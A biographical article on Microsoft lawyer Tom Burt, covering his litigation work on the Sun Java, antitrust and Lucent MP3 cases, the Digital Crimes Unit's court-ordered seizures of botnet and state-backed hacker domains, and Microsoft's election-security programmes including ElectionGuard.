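# Tom Burt: from Microsoft's litigation chief to its head of Customer Security and Trust

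## Legal training and Microsoft's lawsuits, to 2007

Tom Burt is an American lawyer who became Microsoft's public voice on state-backed hacking. He began as a trial lawyer in Seattle and joined Microsoft in 1995. From 1996 to 2007 he ran its litigation group, while the company fought the US government, its rival Sun Microsystems, and many consumers and patent owners in court. He later led Customer Security and Trust, a Microsoft organisation of lawyers, engineers, investigators and policy staff whose Digital Crimes Unit sues hackers.

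### Seattle and the Metro Council case

Burt grew up in western Montana. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' 2019 biography *Tom Burt*, which Microsoft evidently wrote because it refers to "our products", he earned a bachelor's degree in human biology at Stanford and a law degree, magna cum laude, at the University of Washington. He then worked as an associate and later a litigation partner at the Seattle firm Riddell Williams. *Thomas W. Burt*, an entry in Martindale-Hubbell's directory of lawyers, dates the two degrees to 1976 and 1979 and his admission to practise in Washington to 1979. The entry names no employer, but the name and both schools match.

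According to the biography, his practice covered intellectual property lawsuits, environmental class actions and voting rights cases. The biography names none of them, but one voting rights case is easy to identify because it brought down a local government.

The Municipality of Metropolitan Seattle, or Metro, ran the sewers and buses of King County, which had more than 1.4 million residents. Most of its 42 council members also held another local office. In 1989 the US Supreme Court struck down New York City's Board of Estimate because it gave equal votes to officials from boroughs with very different populations. Oldham (2006) recounts in *Metro* that the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington concluded that the same reasoning applied to Metro, and found four plaintiffs. The first, Valerie Cunningham, had already led a campaign against Metro's plan to spray treated sewage sludge in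 a forest near her home. Burt and three colleagues from his firm represented the plaintiffs.

The constitutional rule of "one person, one vote" covers elected bodies but not appointed ones, and Metro argued that its council was appointed. Both sides agreed that the answer depended on how the majority of members got their seats. In *Cunningham v. Municipality of Metropolitan Seattle*, Judge Dwyer (1990) found that 24 of the 42 members joined Metro's council automatically on winning their local elections: the county executive, five mayors, nine county council members and nine Seattle council members. Metro also cited its achievements, including the cleanup of Lake Washington. Dwyer called the cleanup a great historic achievement but held that efficiency and acceptance "cannot justify a denial of equal protection of the laws".

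Burt's clients did less well on the remedy. They wanted a restructuring plan by the end of April 1991, while Metro wanted no deadline. In November 1990, Dwyer set the deadline at April 3, 1992, reasoning that only the state legislature could fix the defect and that local officials were already negotiating a reform. Voters rejected a merger of Metro into the county government in 1991 but approved it in 1992, and Metro ceased to exist on January 1, 1994.

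It is hard to tell how much of this was Burt's work. The court listed the plaintiffs' lawyers alphabetically, so his name coming first doesn't indicate how large his role was.

### The job at Microsoft

Burt took over the litigation group a year after he arrived. Microsoft's press releases list him as associate general counsel in November 1998, deputy general counsel for litigation by January 2001, and also corporate vice president by March 2005. William Neukom at first headed the legal department as general counsel, and eWeek's *Microsoft Lawyer Holds Court* (2002) described him as outgoing in May of that year. Brad Smith was general counsel by January 2003.

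A deputy general counsel is a senior company lawyer who reports to the general counsel. The deputy in charge of litigation decides, or advises the general counsel on, whether to fight a claim, settle it or appeal a loss. The deputy also chooses the outside law firms and works out what the company will say in public, but seldom argues in court. In the largest cases, the general counsel and the chief executive normally make the final decisions.

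The court records fit this description. In the Java case described below, Whyte's (2000) order in *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp* lists Burt alongside lawyers from three outside firms. One of those firms, Preston, Gates & Ellis, had a longer name when it defended the Metro Council against Burt's clients ten years earlier. In the government's antitrust case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *U.S. v. Microsoft Corp* (2001) lists two other lawyers as having argued Microsoft's appeal, with Burt among those on the briefs.

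Filings name Burt and press releases quote him, but neither kind of document shows who at Microsoft made a given decision. The quotations are good evidence of the position he defended in public, but much weaker evidence of what he advised in private.

### Sun's Java suit

Sun developed the Java programming language. Software normally works only on the platform it was written for, such as Windows, so a developer who wants more customers has to write and support several versions. Java removed that need because the same program could run on many systems, as the court explained in a passage that the U.S. Department of Justice later quoted in its own case against Microsoft. This was attractive to developers and a potential threat to Windows, since people might care less about which operating system they had.

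Microsoft licensed Java from Sun in March 1996. Quimbee's case summary, *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp*, explains that Microsoft could build its own products from Sun's technology if they met compatibility requirements. Sun sued in October 1997, claiming that Microsoft had broken the agreement, and Microsoft countersued the same month. If Microsoft's version of Java encouraged people to write programs that ran only on Windows, Sun would lose Java's main selling point.

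On November 17, 1998, Judge Ronald Whyte issued a preliminary injunction against Microsoft, an order that binds a party before trial because the other side seems likely to win. According to Microsoft (1998), the company had to support Sun's Java Native Interface, the standard way for Java programs to call code written for a particular machine. Its development tools also had to switch off certain Microsoft-specific keywords by default, though developers could turn them back on. Microsoft had 90 days to comply and did not have to recall anything.

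Burt's statement that day was unusually candid. He called the matter "a very technical contract interpretation issue" and stressed that the judge had upheld Microsoft's right to modify Java, but he also said that in the court's preliminary view Microsoft "may have overstepped the limitations of our license from Sun". In the rest of the press release, Microsoft said it was confident the full facts would show it had kept to the contract.

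The case then shifted somewhat in Microsoft's favour. After an appeals court ruling in August 1999, Sun had to ask Whyte to reinstate the injunction, and in January 2000 he refused to reinstate it on copyright grounds. *Microsoft Wins Latest Java Skirmish* (Boulton, 2000) reported that in May he effectively dismissed Sun's copyright claims. This probably lowered the cost of a settlement, because copyright law gave owners stronger remedies than contract law did, and Sun now had to rely mostly on the contract and on California's unfair competition law.

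The two companies settled in January 2001. Microsoft agreed to pay $20 million and not to use Sun's "Java Compatible" trademark, which it had not used since 1998 (Microsoft, 2001). The licence, which had two months left, ended at once. In return, Microsoft got seven more years to ship its existing products that contained Sun's technology. Burt said the company was "very pleased with the successful conclusion of this litigation".

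That seems fair on the terms alone, since twenty million dollars was a small sum for Microsoft and it gave up little that it was still using. But the settlement did not end the dispute. Sun sued again, this time for antitrust violations and copyright infringement, and a Microsoft archive of the filings shows that the second case led to a new injunction in January 2003 and an appeal. It ended only in April 2004, when the companies signed a broad cooperation agreement.

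### Consumer vouchers and Burst.com

Sun's second suit was one of many that followed the government's antitrust case. The appeals court held in 2001 that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, which made it much easier for customers and competitors to argue that the company owed them money. The customers argued that they would have paid less for their software without the violations.

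Under a 1977 Supreme Court ruling, federal antitrust law generally gives damages only to direct purchasers, people who bought from the company they accuse. Most people got Windows on a new PC or in a box from a shop, which made them indirect purchasers. California and a number of other states let indirect purchasers sue under state law, and those cases involved the large sums.

California's case settled in January 2003, six weeks before trial, for $1.1 billion. Microsoft (2003) and the plaintiffs' lawyers announced that the settlement covered people and businesses who had bought Microsoft's operating systems, office suites, spreadsheets or word processors for use in the state between February 18, 1995 and December 15, 2001. Instead of cash, they would get vouchers for desktops, laptops and tablets from any manufacturer, any software used with them, and certain accessories. Two-thirds of whatever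 consumers did not claim would go to California's neediest public schools, partly as Microsoft software and partly as vouchers for equipment, training and other companies' software.

The headline figure was therefore the maximum. If consumers had claimed $300 million, schools would have received about $533 million of the remaining $800 million, and Microsoft would apparently have kept the other $267 million. If nobody had claimed anything, the schools would have received about $733 million, so that was the minimum cost to Microsoft. Even this is somewhat overstated, because a copy of its own software costs Microsoft far less than the selling price.

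Later settlements were cheaper in this respect. By October 2003 the company had reached agreements in ten states, and in the newest ones schools would get only half of the unclaimed amount, according to Microsoft's announcement (2003). Courts in 17 other states had dismissed the suits or refused to let them proceed as class actions. Settling where a court had certified a class and fighting elsewhere looks like a deliberate and sensible strategy, though nothing public shows whether Burt or Smith designed it.

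In September 2003, Burt spoke for Microsoft on a settlement far smaller than the California deal, for which Smith had been the spokesman. It was with people who had bought Windows directly from Microsoft's website or through certain marketing campaigns, and the company expected to pay them $10.5 million in all (Microsoft, 2003). The plaintiffs had hoped to represent a much broader group of direct purchasers and millions of indirect ones, but earlier rulings had narrowed the class. One of their lawyers said the remaining members were recovering full damages, so Microsoft saved money because the class was smaller, not because its members accepted a discount. Burt said the settlement would help the company "focus on the future", the same phrase Smith had used about the California deal in January.

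Competitors' suits were harder to price, because they could involve technology as well as past harm. Burst.com, a small company with patents on delivering video and audio faster than real time, sued in June 2002 over patents, trade secrets and antitrust violations. Microsoft asked the court to throw out the antitrust case. Taft (2003) reported in *Judge Gives Mixed Ruling in Sun-Microsoft Case* that Judge J. Frederick Motz refused in January 2003, though with more hesitation than he showed over a similar suit by Be Inc.

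In March 2005 Microsoft agreed to pay Burst $60 million (Microsoft, 2005). Burt said the company had been "confident of prevailing" but had always been open to a reasonable settlement, and he presented the money as the price of a licence that would let Microsoft keep developing Windows Media. Burst's chief executive, Richard Lang, said the licence validated his company's inventions. The agreement set a single sum for the licence and the end of all the claims, so both men could describe the payment as they liked. But $60 million was three times what Sun got in 2001, and a company sure of winning would probably have offered less.

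### The MP3 verdict

The largest award of Burt's time came from a case Microsoft chose to enter. Lucent Technologies, the owner of the research institution Bell Labs, sued the PC makers Gateway and Dell over patents including two on MP3, a format for compressing digital music. The product alleged to infringe was Microsoft's Windows Media Player, which came with their computers. *Big Suits* (2007), published by Lucent's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, reports that Microsoft's lawyers said they expected Lucent to pursue other customers next. So in 2003 Microsoft intervened and sued Lucent, asking for a declaration on an MP3 patent and 12 others. Lucent counterclaimed. The French company Alcatel bought Lucent in 2006, and Judge Rudi Brewster in San Diego split the dispute into six parts for trial.

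The MP3 part of the case went to trial first. On February 22, 2007, the jury found that Microsoft had infringed both patents and awarded $1,538,056,702, which news reports gave as $1.52 billion. Alcatel-Lucent had originally sought $4.5 billion, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The award was large because it was calculated as a percentage of a large base. Directions on Microsoft's *Record Patent Fine Thrown Out* (2007) put the rate at 0.5% and the base at Microsoft's revenue from Windows. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Hit With $1.5B in Damages in MP3 Case* reported Microsoft's account, in which the calculation used the number of Windows copies sold worldwide since May 2003 and the price of the PCs. The second version must be right, because at 0.5%, an award of $1.5 billion implies sales of around $300 billion, far more than Windows earned in under four years. The rate therefore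 applied to the price of the whole PC, including the screen and processor, although the damages were for one feature in a free music player.

Speaking for Microsoft, Burt told the Associated Press that the verdict was "completely unsupported by the law or the facts". He said Microsoft had licensed MP3 from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation that the industry recognised as the licensor, and that the damages were "particularly outrageous" because Microsoft had paid Fraunhofer only $16 million. Alcatel-Lucent's spokeswoman, Mary Lou Ambrus, said only that the company had made strong arguments and was pleased with the decision.

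The comparison with the licence fee is useful up to a point. Patent damages are often meant to approximate what the two sides would have agreed in a negotiation, and the award was about 96 times what Microsoft had paid for MP3. But a licence from one patent owner does not determine what another owner could charge for a different patent. If Alcatel-Lucent's patents were really its own, Microsoft had paid the wrong party, or only one of the two it needed to pay. That prospect worried other companies too, since Apple, Sony and Nokia also had Fraunhofer licences.

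The outcome therefore depended on who owned the patents and whether Media Player used them. In August 2007, Brewster (2007) overturned the verdict in *Lucent Technologies Inc. v. Gateway, Inc.*, giving a different reason for each patent.

Burt's licensing argument won on the '080 patent. The patent came out of a joint project between Fraunhofer and AT&T, Lucent's former parent. Crowell & Moring's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Joint Ownership Rules with a 'Resounding Yes'* (2008) explains that AT&T developed two of the patent's claims alone and two with Fraunhofer. A contributor to even one claim co-owns the whole patent, and all co-owners have to join an infringement suit, which Fraunhofer had not done. Microsoft also already held a licence from one of the owners, so Lucent's claim would have failed even if Fraunhofer had joined.

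The ruling on the other patent, '457, did not depend on the licence. That patent covered a method, and a company infringes a method patent only when the steps are carried out. Microsoft's software contained two MP3 encoders, "Fast" and "High Quality", and according to the legal blog Filewrapper only the second used the patented technique. Lucent's expert testified that Media Player could possibly run the method, but had no proof that it ever had. FindLaw's *Judge Overturns Record $1.5 Million Microsoft Verdict* (the "million" should be "billion") reports that Brewster found this insufficient as a matter of law.

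The judge also rejected the damages calculation and said that if Alcatel-Lucent won on appeal, he would order a new trial instead of restoring the award. Burt's first reaction held up well. A judge may override a jury in this way only when the evidence allows just one reasonable conclusion and the jury reached the opposite one, which is close to what Burt had said in February. His published remarks explained only part of the result, though, since they were about the licence and half of the case failed because of a gap in Lucent's proof.

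The appeals court agreed with Brewster on September 25, 2008, in an opinion by Judge Prost (2008). IPBiz's *CAFC affirms Microsoft win over Alcatel-Lucent in mp3 area* (2008) quotes an email from Burt to the *Boston Globe* calling the ruling "a triumph for common sense in the patent system". Smith had used the same words about Brewster's decision a year earlier, according to the Australian site Good Food (2007). Microsoft may have reused its statement, or the newspaper may have confused the two men. If the attribution is right, Burt was still a deputy general counsel, and still speaking about lawsuits, a year after he left the litigation group according to his official biography.

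## Court actions against botnets and state-backed hackers, 2008 to 2022

Little is known about Burt's work for most of the decade after he left Microsoft's litigation group in 2007. His biographies from the U.S. House of Representatives and Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, next mention a "Digital Trust team" that he apparently led just before Customer Security and Trust, but neither gives the team's dates or explains what it did. During those years Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit (DCU) began suing the operators of botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. No public evidence shows whether Burt was involved in those lawsuits.

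Burt headed Customer Security and Trust by August 2018, when Brad Smith, by then Microsoft's president, identified him as its head in *We are taking new steps against broadening threats to democracy* (2018). The World Economic Forum's profile of Burt lists the DCU as one of eight parts of his organisation, alongside teams for compliance, diplomacy and trade controls. He was therefore responsible for the DCU, but he probably did not run it day to day. Richard Boscovich, a former federal prosecutor, led its legal strategy. Warsaw Security Forum's *Amy Hogan-Burney* says she managed a group that included the DCU, which suggests that a layer of management separated Burt from the unit by 2023.

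It is unclear when the Digital Crimes Unit came under Burt. The bylines on Microsoft's blog can't establish the date because they seem to show people's later titles. In Microsoft's archive, posts from 2023 give Hogan-Burney the title that Burt still held at the time.

Melendez, in *How Microsoft VP Tom Burt protects individuals and governments from cyberattacks*, calls Burt "a lawyer, not a coder" and credits him with helping to thwart Russian attacks on Ukraine through the US courts. It is safer to credit his organisation, which used a procedure it had been using since 2016, and to describe Burt as the executive who answered for it in public.

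### How the DCU takes over a domain

Microsoft set up the DCU in 2008, when the biggest malware threats depended on domains, the names that computers look up to find a server. In an interview with Microsoft, Boscovich compares registering a domain to leasing property. If the tenant uses the property to do harm, a court can take it away, as it can with other assets used in crime. The DCU first tried this in February 2010 against Waledac, a botnet that sent billions of spam messages, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*. A year later it acted against Rustock, which at its peak sent more than 30 billion spam emails a day.

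Investigators first study the malware and its traffic to find the command-and-control servers, which send instructions to infected machines. Lawyers then sue the people behind the servers as "John Does" because nobody knows their names. Microsoft's (2019) complaint against Thallium, a North Korean group, makes ten claims, including computer intrusion, trademark infringement, cybersquatting (registering a domain that trades on someone else's name) and trespass to chattels, an old common-law claim for interfering with another person's movable property. The trademark claims are useful because Microsoft owns the trademarks, whereas most of the hacked accounts and computers belong to its customers.

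The judge hears only Microsoft's side at first because, Boscovich says, hackers who got notice would "just move everything off the domain". For example, in a July 2020 case against a phishing campaign, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia issued its *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause re Preliminary Injunction* (2020) under seal.

Once the judge signs the order, the domain's registry changes its records so that the name leads to a server run by Microsoft, known as a sinkhole. The hackers' own servers keep running, but the seized name no longer leads to them. Infected computers now send their requests for instructions to Microsoft, which ignores the requests but records the addresses they came from. It passes those addresses to internet providers and national computer emergency response teams, which can warn the victims and help them clean their machines.

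Defendants rarely appear in court, so the cases tend to end in default judgments. In the Thallium case, a magistrate judge recommended a default judgment in November 2020, nobody objected, and Judge Liam O'Grady adopted the recommendation in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021).

A court that hears only one side can cause harm, and the clearest example comes from a period in which Burt's role is undocumented. In June 2014 Microsoft got control of 23 domains belonging to No-IP, a company that lets customers attach a fixed name to a computer whose internet address keeps changing. Criminals were using some of those names to control malware. Krebs on Security (2014) reported No-IP's complaint that Microsoft had taken down four million names to reach about 2,000 bad ones. Microsoft had told the court that No-IP "consistently failed" to deal with abuse.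 No-IP replied that it first heard of Microsoft's concerns when someone delivered the court order to its chief executive's home at seven in the morning.

Secrecy makes sense against hackers who would move their servers if warned. But No-IP was an identifiable business with an abuse department, and a judge who had heard from it might have written a narrower order. Microsoft's summary of the case does not mention the outage.

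In 2016, after the Russian hack of the Democratic National Committee, the DCU began using the method against state-backed groups. These groups had few victims, blended into ordinary traffic and, according to Boscovich, sometimes left a domain unused for years before an attack. They also kept registering new domains, and getting a new court order for each one was much too slow. So Microsoft asked for a special master, or court monitor, whom the judge appoints to keep watching a case after it closes. Boscovich says special masters are mostly used in divorce proceedings. When the DCU finds a domain that meets criteria set in advance, it can get a telephone hearing within 24 to 48 hours and take the domain. Microsoft still has to persuade someone independent, though again with no opponent present.

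### Strontium and other state-backed groups

The first target was Strontium, Microsoft's name for the Russian military intelligence hackers also known as Fancy Bear or APT28. Microsoft sued them in Alexandria, Virginia, on August 3, 2016. According to Courthouse News, the complaint described phishing emails that asked people to change their passwords or offered a news story likely to interest them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Internet cop on patrol* reported that one email Microsoft put in evidence showed a mushroom cloud and a link to an article on how US-Russian tensions could start a third world war. The link could install software that recorded keystrokes and collected files. Another component infected USB sticks to reach computers with no network connection.

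Many of the group's domains combined Microsoft product names such as Outlook and OneDrive with words like "security". These names helped fool victims, but they also gave Microsoft an unusually good trademark case.

By July 2017 Microsoft had taken control of 70 of Strontium's command-and-control points, according to *Why Lawyers Are Microsoft's Secret Weapon in Fighting Russian Hackers* (Korosec, 2017). Strontium rented servers from data centres around the world, and Microsoft seized the domain names that led to them rather than the servers themselves. The Daily Beast's *Putin's Hackers Now Under Attack* reported that Microsoft's campaign had also identified more than 120 new targets of Russian spying. For victims unaware they were under attack, this information may have been more useful than the interruption to the spying.

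In August 2018 Microsoft took six more domains, bringing its total to 84 fake websites in 12 actions over two years. One imitated the International Republican Institute, another imitated the Hudson Institute think tank, and others referred to the US Senate. The special master had found "good cause" to believe that Strontium was "likely to continue", but Smith said there was no evidence that anyone had used the six domains in a successful attack. Some security experts told the Associated Press that Microsoft was overreacting to routine surveillance of political organisations. Microsoft launched a free security service for campaigns in the same announcement. Maurice Turner of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which has industry backing, defended Microsoft for being so open about what it found.

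I think the sceptics had a point about the publicity, but their argument against the seizures was weaker, because the best time to seize a phishing domain is before anyone uses it.

On April 6, 2022, six weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft seized seven domains that Strontium had used against Ukrainian institutions, including media organisations, and against government bodies and think tanks in the United States and the European Union that worked on foreign policy. Burt announced the seizure in *Disrupting cyberattacks targeting Ukraine* (2022). Microsoft believed that the hackers were trying to gain long-term access to their targets' systems, steal sensitive information and provide tactical support for the invasion. It redirected the domains to a sinkhole and told Ukraine's government. Burt added that these attacks were "just a small part" of what Microsoft was seeing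 in Ukraine, where it was also helping to defend government networks.

By the end of 2019 Microsoft had also sued groups that it tied to three other governments. Barium, a Chinese group sued in 2017, stole from gaming and internet-content companies. Phosphorus, an Iranian group sued in March 2019, sent tailored phishing messages to journalists, activists and people in business and government. Thallium, a North Korean group, targeted officials, human rights organisations and experts on nuclear proliferation. Microsoft won control of 50 of its domains in December 2019, and Burt announced the case on the company's blog. Because no defendant appeared in court to dispute the evidence, these orders do little to corroborate Microsoft's claims about which government was behind each group. For Strontium, however, a US indictment independently tied the group to Russian military intelligence.

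### Trickbot

Trickbot was a criminal botnet, so the case against it resembled the DCU's older work, but it came just before a US presidential election. The malware appeared in 2016 as a tool that stole bank passwords by secretly hijacking the browser when a victim opened a bank's website. By 2020 the operators were renting out access to infected machines, and their customers used it to install ransomware, which locks up files until the victim pays. *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* (Bajak, 2020) reported that one strain spread this way, Ryuk, disrupted all 250 US facilities of the hospital chain Universal Health Services. US officials feared a similar attack on voter rolls or on the systems that report election results.

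Microsoft began planning the operation against Trickbot in April 2020 but finalised its plan only in October, to give the hackers little time to regroup before the vote, according to MSSP Alert. It obtained an order from the federal court in Virginia on October 6, and Burt announced the operation six days later in Microsoft's *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020). He wrote that Trickbot had infected more than a million devices and that Microsoft had analysed about 61,000 samples of the malware. The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which banks exchange warnings, joined the suit as a plaintiff. Data came from the security firms ESET and Symantec, the Japanese telecoms company NTT, and Black Lotus Labs, part of the network operator Lumen.

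The order covered IP addresses, the numbers that identify particular machines on the internet. It let Microsoft and its partners disable those addresses, make the servers' contents inaccessible and stop the operators from buying or leasing more. Disabling servers is harder than taking domains, because a registry can redirect a domain name wherever the server is, but someone has to switch off each server at its location. A Virginia judge can't compel a hosting company abroad, so Microsoft depended on foreign providers to cooperate.

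Burt's first announcement overstated the operation's effect. He wrote that Trickbot's operators "will no longer be able to initiate new infections" or activate ransomware already on victims' computers, though he also wrote that he expected them to try to revive the botnet. The same day, Krebs on Security reported that the operation did not appear to have completely disabled the botnet, and the security firm Intel 471 saw no significant effect.

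His follow-up, Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020), was more careful and much more informative. It reported that Microsoft had initially identified 69 Trickbot servers and disabled 62. The other seven were infected household or office devices, such as routers, which internet providers had to clean without cutting off their owners. The operators then tried to add 59 servers, and Microsoft disabled 58. By October 18 it had taken down 120 of 128, or 94%. It found and shut down some new servers in under three hours, and one hosting provider acted within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft.

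The 94% figure is a share of the servers Microsoft knew about. It doesn't measure how many computers remained infected or how many attacks took place. The 59 replacements in less than two weeks show how fast the operators could rebuild. Burt's warning against "potentially misleading simplified snapshots" also applies to the 94% figure.

### The dispute over takedowns

Critics doubted that the approach could work for long. Paul Vixie of Farsight Security told Bajak that it "won't scale" because too many addresses were in countries that would not cooperate. Intel 471 predicted little medium- or long-term impact. Burt replied that the work had "always been about disrupting Trickbot's operations during peak election activity". Brett Callow of the security firm Emsisoft thought that even a temporary disruption could limit attacks during the election. Burt also argued that new servers alone were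 not enough, since the operators had to connect them to the infected machines before issuing commands. He reported that the operators had turned to a rival criminal group to distribute their malware.

The early evidence came to support Burt somewhat. Several companies at first saw little effect, but one of them reported signs of an impact on October 20, according to CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption*. Microsoft's later claim that the operation prevented possible ransomware attacks on voting infrastructure is harder to accept, because Burt's posts gave reasons to fear such attacks but no evidence that Trickbot's operators were planning one.

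Any fall in Trickbot's activity that October is also hard to attribute to Microsoft alone, because US Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm, reportedly attacked the botnet in two waves from September 22. Alex Holden of Hold Security told Bajak that the attackers had injected code to confuse the botnet's configuration. This temporarily cut most infected machines off from their servers, but the botnet recovered. CyberScoop's *Cyber Command, Microsoft take action against TrickBot botnet before Election Day* reported that Microsoft and ESET said their operation was separate. The overlap affects Burt's server counts less, because the military operation, as Holden described it, interfered with instructions and did not remove servers.

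One legal objection is that Microsoft stretched trademark law, which exists mainly to stop sellers from confusing buyers. The objection is weak for Strontium, whose domains imitated Microsoft's names to deceive people, but stronger for botnets. Trickbot could run a server without a fake Microsoft website, so Microsoft has to argue that the malware corrupts Windows while the customer still sees Microsoft's name on it and blames the company. Courts have accepted trademark claims against botnets. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, the case against the Necurs botnet, the court found that Microsoft had established its trademark and computer intrusion claims. But the defendants never appeared, and a court deciding by default generally takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so such wins are weaker precedents than contested ones.

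The DCU first added a copyright claim in the Trickbot case, over the malware's use of Microsoft's code. Burt's reason was that more countries have copyright laws than computer crime laws. The DCU later built a faster procedure on this idea, sending copyright notices directly to hosting providers when malware uses Microsoft's programming interfaces. Boscovich justifies the procedure by saying that US courts ruled such interfaces copyrightable in *Google v. Oracle* in 2021, which overstates the decision. The Supreme Court only assumed, for the sake of argument, that copyright covered the code, and ruled for Google because its copying was fair use.

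The most basic objection is that hackers can register new domains. The DCU replies that replacing them takes time and money. Boscovich says the aim with state-backed groups was to force them to "harden their infrastructure", which makes their operations more expensive and complicated. The DCU can sometimes block domains in advance. Necurs generated its domains with an algorithm, and in March 2020 Microsoft worked out the formula and blocked more than six million names before the botnet could use them. This is harder to do when a group picks its names by hand.

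Burt wrote in October 2020 that 23 operations since 2010 had "rescued" over 500 million devices from criminals. Microsoft's *Digital Crimes Unit* page, updated after 2024, gives 30 operations but the same figure of over 500 million devices. Either the later operations freed comparatively few devices or nobody recalculated the total, so the figure is a poor measure of what the work achieved under Burt.

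Microsoft acted against Strontium 12 times in the two years to August 2018, or once every two months, but only three more times before April 2022, or roughly once every 14 months. Perhaps the domain seizures made lookalike domains too expensive to be worth using. But Strontium may also have learned to avoid Microsoft's trademarks, or Microsoft may have become worse at finding the group's domains. Whatever the reason, Strontium was still attacking targets in Ukraine, the United States and the European Union in 2022.

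## Public work on elections, secrecy orders and state-backed attacks, 2017 to 2022

Lawsuits against hackers were one part of Burt's job. According to Microsoft, Customer Security and Trust (CST) also made sure that products followed the company's internal security rules, answered law enforcement requests for customer data, handled compliance with trade sanctions and promoted international rules on hacking.

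This breadth probably explains why a lawyer became the company's spokesman on state-backed attacks. When Microsoft accuses a government of hacking, it has to warn the victims, decide whether to name those victims publicly, perhaps go to court, and deal with officials in several countries. Burt's teams did much of this work. The technical findings came from the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center, so he could announce them without being an engineer.

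Burt's job also put him in awkward positions. His organisation handed customers' data to the government under court orders while he asked Congress to limit the secrecy around those orders. And he warned the public about hackers while his staff checked whether Microsoft's products met the company's security rules.

### The Aspen disclosure

Burt launched the Defending Democracy Program in April 2018. Microsoft's *Announcing the Defending Democracy Program* (2018) listed four aims: to protect campaigns from hacking, make online political advertising more transparent, help election officials deal with cyber threats, and counter disinformation. Burt left out advertising when he described the programme's goals to Congress the next year.

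On July 19, 2018, Burt told the Aspen Security Forum that someone had set up a fake Microsoft domain for phishing attacks on three candidates in that year's congressional elections. He withheld their names for privacy reasons but said their positions made them interesting both to spies and to anyone who wanted to disrupt an election. VOA reported that Microsoft had worked with the US government to take down the fake domains and that the hackers had not infected any of the staff they targeted.

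Reports disagree about whether Burt blamed Russia. Kelleher (2018), in *Microsoft Says Russia Has Already Tried to Hack 3 Campaigns*, wrote that he traced the attacks to a group widely believed to belong to Russian military intelligence, while VOA wrote that he did not identify the source. But he mentioned Microsoft's court injunction in Virginia, which was against Strontium, and The Daily Beast used this as the starting point for an investigation. A week later it identified one target as Claire McCaskill, a Democratic senator from Missouri facing a close race. McCaskill confirmed the attempt and said it had failed, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018).

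The hackers had targeted McCaskill's staff in August 2017, 15 months before the election. The Hill's *Russian hackers targeted McCaskill's office* reported that their emails told recipients their passwords had expired and led them to a copy of the Senate's login page. Microsoft seized one of the fake sites that October. But Burt had said Microsoft discovered the fake domain "earlier this year". Perhaps he was thinking of the other two candidates or got the date wrong. Either way, the attack on McCaskill was weaker evidence of a new Russian campaign in 2018 than his audience would have assumed. He did tell them that Russia seemed less active than in 2016, but warned that this could change before the vote.

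### AccountGuard and old voting machines

In August 2018 Burt announced AccountGuard, a free service that warned political organisations when state-backed hackers attacked their accounts. It was open to US candidates at every level of government, the campaigns of sitting members of Congress, party committees, technology firms that mainly served these groups, and nonprofits working on policy or democracy (Microsoft, 2018). Members also got security training and early access to new security features. They had to use Office 365, Microsoft's paid office software.

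The service's most useful feature was probably that staff could enrol their personal Outlook.com and Hotmail accounts. Hackers may try both a campaign's own system and its employees' private email, and Microsoft could spot patterns across the two that would not be visible in either alone. Burt acknowledged that the service covered only Microsoft accounts. The service also gave campaigns a reason to buy Office 365.

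Burt reported early results from AccountGuard to the House Judiciary Committee in September 2019. The service then covered organisations in 26 countries, and Microsoft had sent them 838 warnings of state-backed attacks (Burt, 2019, *Written Testimony of Tom Burt*). He said US organisations should be particularly concerned because they were the targets in 95% of the attacks. But the service started in the United States and reached Europe only in February 2019, so most of its members may have been American. To show that US organisations faced a higher risk, he would have needed to give the number of members in each country.

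The most practical part of his testimony was about voting machines. Microsoft had found certified voting systems still running Windows 7, which it planned to stop supporting in January 2020, so it offered free security updates for them through the end of that year. But a machine's software had to match the version federal testers had approved, so even a small security patch meant certifying the machine again. Officials therefore had to choose between leaving a known flaw unpatched and using an uncertified machine. Of the 57 certified systems, 52 met a standard from 2005, and the other five met one from 2002 that had no security requirements. Burt asked Congress to press for rules that allowed routine patches. He was right about the rules, but Microsoft's decision to end support was also part of the problem.

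### How ElectionGuard counts votes

Microsoft announced ElectionGuard in May 2019 as free software that manufacturers could build into voting machines. It produces a second, encrypted count alongside the normal one, so that outsiders can check the result without seeing how anyone voted. The software builds on the work of Josh Benaloh, a Microsoft cryptographer who has published on verifiable elections since 1985.

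Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara vote on a question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Ann votes 1, Ben 0 and Cara 1. The machine hides each vote by adding a secret random number: 41 for Ann, 17 for Ben and 68 for Cara. It then publishes the totals, 42, 17 and 69. Nobody can tell how Ben voted, because 17 could be 0 plus 17 or 1 plus 16. But anyone can add the three published numbers and get 128. If officials then reveal that the secret numbers add up to 126, anyone can work out that there were two yes votes without opening any ballot.

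The real system uses more complicated arithmetic on very large numbers, but the principle is the same. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to combine encrypted votes into an encrypted total and decrypt only that total, according to Microsoft's *Protecting democratic elections through secure, verifiable voting*.

The three-ballot version has two weaknesses. A rigged machine could record Ann's vote as 50, and officials could lie about the 126. ElectionGuard is meant to fix both by publishing, with the results, mathematical proofs that each ballot stays within the voting limits and that the decrypted total is correct. Anyone can write a program, called a verifier, to check the proofs. Several local people, called guardians, hold shares of the decryption key. If enough of them conspired, they could read individual ballots, but a verifier would detect any change to the total.

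Each voter also gets a code that they can look up after the election to confirm that their encrypted ballot was included in the count. The code doesn't reveal the vote, so voters can't use it to prove how they voted to someone who is paying or threatening them.

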